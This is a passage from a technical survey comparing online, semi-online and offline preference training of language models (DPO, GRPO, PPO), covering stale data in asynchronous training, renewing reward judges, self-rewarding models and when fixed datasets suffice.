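| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

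(Lanchantin and colleagues' own table has the headings of its two middle columns the wrong way round, as the format of the error margins and a second table with some of the same figures make clear. Their average gain for online over offline DPO on AlpacaEval, 56.6%, follows the wrong headings and should be about 58%.)

Offline DPO nearly doubled the first AlpacaEval score, and online DPO added another 30 points. Semi-online DPO came close to online DPO on three of the four measures. But on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as judge, s = 10 scored only 4.8 points above offline DPO and 7.4 points below online DPO, and the gap with online DPO is larger than the error margins. At s = 100, training was too unstable to use. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, such a run would go through all the prompts about three times between refreshes.

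This tolerance is consistent with the shuffling test of Tang and colleagues, in which lightly shuffling the order of an online run's data did no harm. Shuffling differs slightly from raising s because it also trains the policy on responses from later versions of itself, which is impossible in a real run.

### Generating and training in parallel

Generating new responses less often also makes training faster. A language model writes a response one token at a time, but training can process all the tokens of a finished response together. The two jobs need different software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for generation, wrote responses with a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than a popular training library did.

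In a synchronous system, training starts only after every response in the batch is complete, and generation resumes only after training has updated the policy. A few long responses can hold up everything else. In an asynchronous system, some processors only generate responses and others only train. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls them actors and learners. If generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, a synchronous step takes 100 seconds. Running both at once reduces this to 60, but the policy then trains on responses from its previous version. Overlapping the same two jobs can at most double the speed, and does so when they take equally long.

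Noukhovitch and colleagues first measured how much training on stale responses hurts performance. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise forum posts, using a large gold reward model in place of human raters. Each run lasted 256 steps, and they varied the interval between generating new responses from 1 to 64 steps. At an interval of 64, the policy generates responses only four times.

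PPO did best at an interval of 1, almost as well at 2, and progressively worse after that. At every interval, though, its results fell on about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Stale data therefore slowed PPO's progress along that curve, and a longer run might recover some of the loss. Online DPO was much more robust to stale data and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at an interval of 64. This robustness seems to come from the contrast between two responses in the DPO loss, because a method that also used two responses per prompt but fine-tuned the policy only on the better one lost much of its performance on stale data.

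Larger policies also tolerated stale responses better. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy came close to the best result even at an interval of 64, while the 410-million-parameter policy fell well short at 16 and 32. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that larger policies learned more from a shuffled record. Larger reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't make the policy more tolerant of stale responses.

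Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous version of online DPO in which training runs one step behind generation. They compared it with the synchronous version on instruction following, where GPT-4o judged answers against human-written ones, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| | Quality, synchronous | Quality, asynchronous | Time, synchronous | Time, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
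| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 230 (no unit given) | 142 |
| Rho 1B, GSM8K | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

The paper describes its asynchronous runs as 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed. Measured as reductions in time, the gains are 38% and 41%. The paper also acknowledges that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat its set-up, so the speed advantage depends on the baseline. The evidence on quality is more robust, at least for a delay of one step.

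Generation and training rarely take equally long, so some processors still sit idle. When generation was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare time to train two or three times on each batch. This raised the win rate of the two smaller policies for the same number of responses. When training was slower, they generated four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. This reached the same win rate in half as many steps, and about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. Both adjustments left the policy further from the reference model at the same win rate.

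### How much staleness a run can tolerate

Larger systems often allow delays of more than one step. *DORA* (2026) presents one such system and describes a common safeguard, which is a fixed limit on how many versions may separate the policy that generated a response from the policy being trained on it. This limit counts updates regardless of their size.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO without correction for stale data. They varied the refresh interval, S, and the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each update. The table gives the number of updates before the training reward suddenly collapsed, which was the same for both models.

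| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

The product of the refresh interval S and the learning rate η predicts which runs collapse. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the refresh interval therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. The product roughly limits how far the policy can move between refreshes, so near the collapse threshold, a longer interval mainly divides the same movement into more, smaller steps.

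Song, Xu and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain this. Stale data distort the update both because the responses come from an older policy and because GRPO weights them by the ratio of new to old probabilities. Under their assumptions, the total distortion is at most proportional to the distance the policy has moved since the last refresh, so it returns to zero at each refresh. Collapse also requires the distortion to keep pushing the policy in the direction it was already going. They model this feedback but do not prove that it occurs in real networks.

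Once a run is unstable, the learning rate alone determines when it collapses. A lower rate can postpone the collapse without preventing it, and some unstable runs improved at first, so a short trial that goes well is weak evidence that a long run will. However, at S = 32, four runs with slightly lower learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, remained stable for about 1,400 updates. The collapse times are regular partly because the experiment could record a collapse only at a refresh, which at S = 32 first occurs at update 32. Most settings also had only one run. Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, followed the same pattern but took twice as many updates to collapse at each unstable learning rate.

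By this measure, the mathematics run of Lanchantin and colleagues at s = 100 should have failed. Its learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gives a product of 10⁻⁴, about 30 times the value at which the GRPO runs collapsed. The different loss may partly explain why it did not fail, and so may a setting in the optimiser, Adam. Adam normally rescales updates so that even a small gradient moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate. A constant called epsilon limits this rescaling. Lanchantin and colleagues set epsilon 10,000 times higher for mathematics than for open-ended instructions, so small gradients produced small updates in the mathematics run. On open-ended instructions, where epsilon had its usual low value, training at s = 100 was unstable. Other settings also differed, but the contrast fits the idea that how far the model moves matters more than how many steps it takes.

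Training can tolerate a longer delay if the algorithm corrects for it. *GAC* (2026) tests a method that controls how closely gradients align during asynchronous training. At a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B trained with this method averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous GRPO. Two earlier corrections scored four to five points lower. At a staleness of 32, plain GRPO collapsed, while the corrected version continued to learn.

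Another approach is to keep stale responses out of training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while the model is still writing a response from the delay while the finished response waits for training. Faster generation shortens the first but can lengthen the second if training can't keep up. The paper's method, PACE, estimates both delays and uses them, along with the number of responses waiting, to decide which responses to reject before training. GRPO adds another delay because it compares responses within a group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finished responses grow stale while they wait for the slowest one in their group.

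### Why online DPO matched GRPO

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO did about as well as GRPO on mathematics. In 2024, iterative DPO had done worse than PPO, and on code it had done worse than the model without alignment. Because GRPO is closely related to PPO, the newer result seems to reverse the earlier one.

With an automatic checker, DPO and GRPO turn out to be more alike than their formulas suggest. Let g(y) be the change in the policy's weights that most directly makes response y more likely. Suppose that K answers to a problem include m correct and n incorrect ones. GRPO, in the version that divides by the spread of the scores, gives each correct answer an advantage of √(n/m) and each incorrect answer −√(m/n). Averaging over the group gives

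GRPO update = (√(mn) / K) × ( average g of the correct answers − average g of the incorrect answers )

DPO update = w × ( g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) )

Here w is positive and shrinks as the policy separates the pair. Both updates make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and they differ only in how much they weight each problem or pair. The GRPO weight is 0.5 if four of eight answers are correct and about 0.33 if only one is. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this equivalence for right-or-wrong scores and updates without clipping. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, which changes the weight but not the form of the update. They also refreshed the policy at every step, so clipping had no effect.

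Their other tests fit this result. Averaging the DPO loss over every pair of correct and incorrect answers was not substantially different from using one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss also made no substantial difference, and raising GRPO's group size from 8 to 12 didn't help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stronger result from another paper, in which GRPO with two answers per problem matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks.

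The similarity between DPO and GRPO breaks down when scores are graded. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with four responses that score 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If GRPO is given only the first two, it makes the second less likely. If it is given all four, it makes the second more likely, because that response now scores above average. DPO treats a pair the same way regardless of the other responses. This may be why DPO and GRPO differed more on open-ended instructions, where the reward model gives graded scores. Online DPO was 7.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 as judge, but GRPO was 3.9 points ahead on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as judge.

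None of this explains why iterative DPO did so badly on code, since it used the same loss with nearly perfect labels. Generating new responses infrequently could have hurt it, but this seems unlikely to explain a result below the starting model, because Noukhovitch and colleagues' online DPO still learned with only four rounds of generation.

The experiments also differ in which method was tuned more carefully. Xu and colleagues used much larger batches and a moving reference model for PPO, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues used a moving reference model for DPO but not for GRPO. The models and tasks differed too. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a newer model that could already solve about a third of the NuminaMath problems, so it gave both correct and incorrect answers to many of them.

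How each experiment handled problems the model couldn't solve may matter most. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each programming problem, and for many problems all five were wrong. They then used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner, so half of each such pair was still offline data, and the model might never have written that solution itself. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair by making the failed program much less likely, without making the correct one likely enough to appear. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems the model couldn't solve, so both answers in every pair came from the model.

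## Who judges the new responses, and does the judge need renewing?

Most online runs renew the responses throughout training but keep the same judge. A reward model fitted beforehand has learned to separate good responses from bad ones in its dataset, but the policy soon writes different ones. Suppose the better answers about Paris in the dataset usually name more sights. A reward model that mostly counts sights will judge those pairs well. Once the policy lists a dozen sights every time, the count no longer distinguishes its answers. The unchanged reward model is then a poor judge, because the quality of an answer now depends on whether a visitor could reach all the sights in a day, which the old comparisons hardly tested.

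Tang and colleagues tracked this decline in their simulated setting by checking how often the frozen proxy agreed with the golden model on pairs from successive stages of an online run. Agreement fell as the policy moved away from the stored responses. They suggest this partly explains why online policies eventually get worse.

Unfamiliar responses may not be the only cause. As a policy improves, its two answers to a prompt can also become closer in quality, and close pairs are hard for any judge, even one retrained on the policy's latest responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 62% of human labels when the rewards differ by 0.5. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar pattern in comparisons where Meta's annotators marked how strongly they preferred the winner. The helpfulness reward model picked the same winner in 80.7% of the pairs where annotators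 found it significantly better, but in only 54.7% of those where they found the difference negligible or were unsure.

### Fresh human judgments every week

Anthropic tried to keep the judge up to date in an early project. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had noticed that their reward models (which they call preference models) became less reliable at high scores. They blamed a lack of data, since few of the stored responses were that good. Their remedy was a loop that they repeated about once a week:

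1. Train the best policy they could, using PPO and the current reward model.
2. Let crowdworkers converse with it and choose between two responses at each turn.
3. Mix the new comparisons with the old ones and train new reward models on all of them.
4. Train new policies with these reward models, and start again.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the crowdworkers were given several versions of the policy at once.

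The last reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected up to then. It agreed with people on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs from a stage in which an earlier reward model had picked the best of several samples, and 67% of pairs from the online policies. Its training data included all three kinds of response, so staleness can hardly explain the decline. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. If every pair had the same difference in reward, shrinking that difference from about 1.05 to 0.71 would lower even a perfect judge's agreement from 74% to 67%.

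Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online dataset to those trained with the original, static one. But the online dataset was about 20% larger, and the later runs also used better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies of 52 billion parameters, trained only for helpfulness. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early models. The other's learned from the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the three sources. The training settings were identical, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

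Both policies in this experiment generated their own responses and trained on them with PPO, so the result concerns the judge's data, not online generation. The mixture was a fixed dataset by the time training began. It may have worked better because some of its responses came from policies like the one about to be trained, or because those responses were better. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it is good evidence that replacing two thirds of the old comparisons (about 30,000) with comparisons from the two later stages can lead to a better policy.

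### Preference rounds at Meta

Meta's developers used a similar routine for Llama 2. They collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before training each new version, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses, because they had concluded that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

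The first four versions were trained with fine-tuning rather than PPO. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the newest reward model picked the best, and fine-tuning made that answer more likely. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures. Completely replacing old answers with new ones can therefore make a model worse at some tasks. The developers kept training the reward models on old comparisons as well as new ones.

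*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared responses from two different models and often improved the better one by editing it. Their prompts became more complex as the models improved. The developers trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds. The policy generates no responses during DPO training, so this is iterative DPO with human labellers.

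Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which PPO beat DPO, because those trained DPO on an old dataset, while Meta gave it recent responses and fresh labels in every round. Meta's reports show that the company thought renewing the judge was worthwhile, but not how much it helped, because neither report compares a renewed judge with one left unchanged.

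### What recent open recipes renew

Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2025 with its data and intermediate checkpoints, has the best-documented recent recipe. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter models' training after supervised fine-tuning. Its figures come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

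| Stage | Who writes the responses? | Who judges them? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for Think, about 200,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker model | Nobody; the stronger model's response counts as better | Offline |
| DPO for Instruct, about 260,000 pairs | Other models for most pairs, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B; 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations | Nobody for 125,000 pairs, a GPT model for another 125,000 | Offline |
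| Reinforcement learning for both, about 105,000 prompts | The current policy | Automatic checks | Online |

No stage of the Olmo 3 recipe needs an updated preference judge. The preferences come from a fixed dataset, and the online stage uses checks that apply to any answer the policy gives. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using newer models to write the pairs did not alone improve on the previous generation's data, but deliberately making the rejected responses worse improved performance. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, defends DPO as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on.

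Producing a fixed dataset still takes computation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU hours on one supercomputer to generate material for fine-tuning, DPO and the selection of reinforcement learning prompts. During reinforcement learning, generating responses took more time and energy than training on them.

After releasing the models, Ai2 continued the online stage for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with further passes over the same prompts, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. VentureBeat quotes gains of more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. If the judge had been going stale, such a long extension should have been risky. But these benchmarks measure the kinds of skill that automatic checks reward, so they give little information about open-ended conversation.

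Ai2's newest language models, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), are base models without alignment training, so they offer no new alignment recipe. Other open developers have kept the same building blocks. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The Japanese developers of LLM-jp-4 built a separate DPO dataset for each of their two models (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Apertus 1.5 reverses the usual order, applying reinforcement learning before DPO and then adding a final alignment stage (*Represented but misread*, 2026).

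Many of the strongest open models of 2026 rely more on online training. Finbarr Timbers, who also worked on Olmo 3, observes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DPO has started to disappear from the leading recipes, and that preferences now enter through the reinforcement learning stage. Several of these recipes also use a new kind of judge. Developers first train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and code. A general model, the student, then writes its own responses, and training minimises

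KL(π ‖ π_teacher)

where π is the student and π_teacher the specialist for that prompt. This is the divergence from the RLHF objective with a teacher in place of the reference model. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, that word adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the estimate. The feedback therefore applies to each token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for a whole response. MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026 with about six teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use more than ten. Nemotron's developers run it twice and refresh the teachers in between, so they renew the judge without collecting new human comparisons.

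### Another language model as the judge

A large language model that follows written instructions can judge responses without first being trained on a preference dataset. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L as the judge and started the policy from the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. They trained the offline versions on stored human preferences. Human raters compared the best online and offline versions and scored each response from 1 to 5.

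| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average mark, online | Average mark, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

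Judging by the exact percentages, each sample probably had only 50 to 100 comparisons, but the splits are too lopsided to be chance. The online advantage also isn't limited to one loss function. On summaries, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps while online DPO's kept rising. The raters saw the best version of each, so the late drop doesn't explain their preference.

In another experiment relevant to staleness, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's judgments of stored responses. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with PaLM 2-L judging directly. Both policies used the same loss and generated their own responses, and the judgments came originally from PaLM 2-L in both cases. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model's failure to generalise as the policy changed.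 That is probably part of the reason, but a reward model only approximates the judge it learned from, so it would have made some additional mistakes even on the old responses.

PaLM 2-L was frozen too. It probably stayed reliable for longer than a judge trained on a narrow set of pairs, because its ability to judge came from broad training. It could still have had lasting biases that a policy can learn to exploit. For example, the online policies wrote much longer responses, and both people and language models often favour length. When Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length, online DPO still scored highest.

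*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) has the language model score each response instead of choosing between two, and finds that these scores agree with human preferences more often than its choices do.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Guo and colleagues also trained three policies on the helpfulness task, changing only the judge's instructions. The original instructions asked for helpful responses, the second set for "helpful and short" ones, and the third for "helpful and very short" ones. The starting model's average score was 3.19.

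| Instructions to the judge | Average length | Average mark from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

This test shows adaptability in both senses. The developers changed what they wanted by editing a sentence, without collecting new human labels or training a new reward model. The policy's output then changed a great deal, but the judge could still steer it.

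A fixed dataset can't provide this evidence, even if a language model relabels it to favour short responses. Suppose the stored responses to a prompt have between 100 and 140 tokens. Relabelling can make the 100-token response the winner, but no pair compares a 60-token response with a 40-token one. Offline training may still push the policy towards much shorter responses, but nobody has judged whether those are still good. In the online run, once the policy's responses average 100 tokens, some samples have only 80, and the judge compares those. Training on these comparisons shortens the responses further, so the judge then compares even shorter samples.

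Shorter responses earned considerably lower marks. The "short" policy kept about 60% of the improvement over the starting model's average mark, and the "very short" policy only 8%. Length is also about the easiest property to recognise, so a judge that follows an instruction about length may not follow one about honesty or impartiality equally well. Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 sampled responses, far more than one person could judge to adapt a model to their own taste.

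### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy also labels its own responses, so the judge is always as recent as the policy. Guo and colleagues consider the idea promising because judging a response is a different task from writing one, and a model may be better at judging. They note one drawback, that the judge can never be larger than the policy.

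Whether a policy can learn from such a judge depends on how the model judges. Some methods ask it for a verdict in words. Others, as *SAIL* (2026) explains in a paper on image generation, use a DPO-trained model directly as a reward model, scoring a response by how much more probable training has made it. Let p be the probability that y₁ beats y₂ according to the current policy's own scores. If training uses p as a soft label, the way DP3O uses its preference model's estimates, the current policy already minimises the loss, so it learns nothing. If training instead labels the higher-scoring response the winner, the policy becomes more confident in its existing ranking, whether or not that ranking is right. Any improvement has to come from something else, for instance a judge that generalises well to responses the policy has only just begun to write. Consistent with this, in the earlier experiments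 of Zhang and colleagues, a judge derived from the policy's own probabilities helped iterative DPO less than a separate preference model did.

Meta met a limit of self-training when it developed Llama 3's programming skills. The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved markedly when they trained on data from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and in early experiments, training on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. Meta then had software check each program for errors and run it against tests that the model had written. When a program failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. This outside check let the developers repeat the process over several rounds, each with better data. Meta used these data for supervised fine-tuning,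 not preference training, but the difficulty is similar, because a model that can't recognise its own mistakes will pass them on to the next round.

### What a result owes to the labeller

Guo and colleagues varied the size of the judge on the summarisation task and kept the policy, the loss and the online procedure the same. They used Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Judge | Online DPO's win rate against the starting model | Against offline DPO |
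|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the policy's own size | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

All three policies learned from their own fresh responses, but only the one with the largest judge, PaLM 2-L, beat offline DPO. With the smallest judge, online training did worse than training on a fixed set of human preferences, although human raters rated the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46. Much of online training's large lead on summaries therefore comes from using PaLM 2-L as the judge.

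Online training can beat offline training even with a weak judge, though a stronger one helps more. On the helpfulness task, an online policy based on PaLM 2-S beat its offline counterpart in 59.4% of comparisons when the smaller PaLM 2-XS was the judge, and in 89.3% when PaLM 2-L was. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) also finds that, for models that process images as well as text, online DPO can improve a model with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but a 34-billion-parameter judge improves it more consistently across benchmarks.

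A strong judge may also give the policy knowledge that it could have acquired without preference training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, 2024) examined recipes in which a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's judgments. Almost all the improvement in the second stage came from GPT-4 being a stronger model than GPT-3.5. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-stage recipes. The main comparisons of Guo and colleagues include no policy trained on answers from their judge, PaLM 2-L, so they can't show how much of online DPO's lead could have been achieved by just imitating the judge.

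## When does a fixed dataset do as well or better?

Many public preference datasets contain responses from models stronger than the one being trained, so a fixed dataset can include answers that a weak policy would rarely produce. Training on these answers can help more than training on the policy's own, even when the same judge labels both. Offline training is also more robust than online training when the labels are very poor. Two recent projects report results close to those of online training without generating responses during training, but both relied mainly on response pairs that the model had generated before training.

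### Three models and two rounds

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, a model trained on either fixed pairs or pairs it had generated just before that round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, while Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had only had supervised fine-tuning.

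The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts. Various language models had written four answers to each prompt, and each pair combines the answer that GPT-4 scored highest with one of the other three chosen at random. For the self-generated pairs, the current model wrote two answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the change during the latest round in brackets.

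| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 (+3.1) | 20.8 (+12.7) | 6.0 (+0.2) |
| Self-generated | 34.0 (+9.5) | 13.7 (+5.6) | 4.2 (−1.6) |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 (+0.1) | 23.8 (+3.0) | 6.4 (+0.5) |
| Fixed, then self-generated | 40.6 (+12.8) | 33.3 (+12.5) | 4.9 (−1.1) |
| Self-generated, then fixed | 36.4 (+2.3) | 22.2 (+8.5) | 5.7 (+1.5) |
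| Self-generated, then self-generated | 44.5 (+10.5) | 19.2 (+5.5) | 5.6 (+1.3) |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers, and Phi-2 always did better with the fixed data. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the fixed data in the first round, but after that round its own answers helped four times as much as more fixed data. It reached 33.3% with the fixed data first and its own answers second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

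Phi-2's results are weak evidence, because a win rate near 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points. The design also puts the self-generated data at a disadvantage. The model wrote only two answers per prompt, while iterative DPO usually chooses from many, and the two were probably often close in quality and hard for a small judge to rank. In the second round, the fixed data is at a disadvantage instead, because the model apparently trains on the same pairs again.

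### Two stages and a boundary

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes an answer that the labeller would rate highly, so it needs diverse data from elsewhere. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it writes good answers often enough to learn from them, and the quality of the data matters more.

A test of this on Zephyr used another dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both answers in each pair. GPT-4 preferred these answers to UltraFeedback's winners 58.8% of the time. Training on them in the first round raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as training on its own answers. After a first round on UltraFeedback, training on the Llama answers raised the win rate by 8.6 points. Better answers helped more in the later stage, as the account predicts.

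The evidence on diversity is less convincing. Sun and colleagues measure it by the difference in log-probability between the two answers in a pair, which reflects the contrast within pairs more than the variety of the dataset. In the second round with Llama-3, training on new fixed pairs gained 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for repeating the UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for self-generated data. The new pairs closed more than half of the gap, so some of Zephyr's apparent change of stage may come from training on the same pairs twice.

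Sun and colleagues test which stage a model is in by having the labeller compare each of the model's two answers with each of the two stored answers, for 2,000 prompts. If the model's answers win more than half the time, it should train on them, and otherwise on the stored ones. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO.

Their justification starts from an ideal policy π_G that reproduces the labeller's preferences:

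p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( log π_G(y₁ | x) − log π_G(y₂ | x) )

The better source of data is the one whose probabilities rank answers more like π_G does. Sun and colleagues assume that the model and the source of the stored data write very different answers, so each gives its own answers a higher probability than the other's. For a pair with one answer from each, the model's ranking then agrees with the labeller's exactly when the labeller prefers the model's answer. Counting how often the labeller prefers each source's answers is therefore enough to identify the better source.

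Llama-3's answers won 62% of comparisons at the start and more after either kind of first round. Phi-2's never won more than 25%. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round on fixed data, in line with its change of sides. (The paper's formula for this score counts the stored answers' wins, which contradicts its own decision rule, so the numerator must be a slip.)

The test failed for Zephyr after the model had trained for a round on its own answers. PairRM preferred these to the stored answers in 58% of comparisons, yet fixed data then helped more. Sun and colleagues argue that the self-generated answers were of lower quality, because they won only 46% of comparisons in a GPT-4 evaluation like the one run on the Llama-3 data. But the test was supposed to measure quality, and PairRM and GPT-4 ranked the two sets of answers differently. AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge.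 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary depends on the labeller, and here the labeller's boundary did not match the evaluator's.

Further experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-6.9B and another loss, SLiC-HF. Across all the experiments, the test picked the better source in 22 of 24 cases. In the other failure, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained with SLiC-HF on its own answers after a round on fixed data.

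The count overstates the evidence for two stages. Only Zephyr crossed the boundary; Llama-3 was always above it, and Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia were always below it. The experiments also used one labeller and one main fixed dataset. They support the modest rule that a model should train on whichever answers a good judge prefers, but they don't establish that models in general pass through two stages.

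### Where the best responses lie

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when online sampling is worthwhile, using small artificial problems and full-size language models. They concluded that it depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the highest-reward responses. If it already gives them a high probability, supervised training on the preferred responses in a fixed dataset can be enough. If it rarely produces them, on-policy sampling usually helps because it gradually moves the policy towards them. A loss that also makes bad responses less likely has a separate benefit.

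The two directions of KL divergence may explain why supervised training changes the policy more slowly than reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses do. Let π be the policy being trained and π* the target policy. Supervised training behaves like minimising KL(π* ‖ π), which is large if π gives too little probability to any of the good responses. Training therefore spreads probability across all of them, and each one gains slowly. Reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses behave more like minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which is large if π gives responses that π* would not. Concentrating on a few good responses can reduce this divergence, so the policy changes faster.

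On this account, a weak model should need on-policy sampling most, which seems to contradict the results for Zephyr and Phi-2. The source of the fixed data may explain part of the conflict. Tajwar and colleagues describe datasets whose responses typically come from the reference model, so the best responses are rare there too. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, some of them much stronger than Phi-2. If a model gives a really good answer 1% of the time, two samples per prompt will include one for only about 2% of prompts, while the fixed dataset may have one for most of them. An online run that often draws new samples from the updated model can improve gradually by learning from slightly better answers, but Sun and colleagues drew all the samples for a round from a single version of the model.

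The Chatbot Arena votes were the exception in several tests by Tang and colleagues. When training only imitated the winning responses, the offline policy did slightly better than the online one at high KL divergence. With IPO, the two performed similarly at 3 billion parameters, though not at 770 million. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winners may be enough for these data. This may be because fine-tuning had already enabled their starting model to write similar answers, but they did not test this explanation.

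### When the labels are mostly noise

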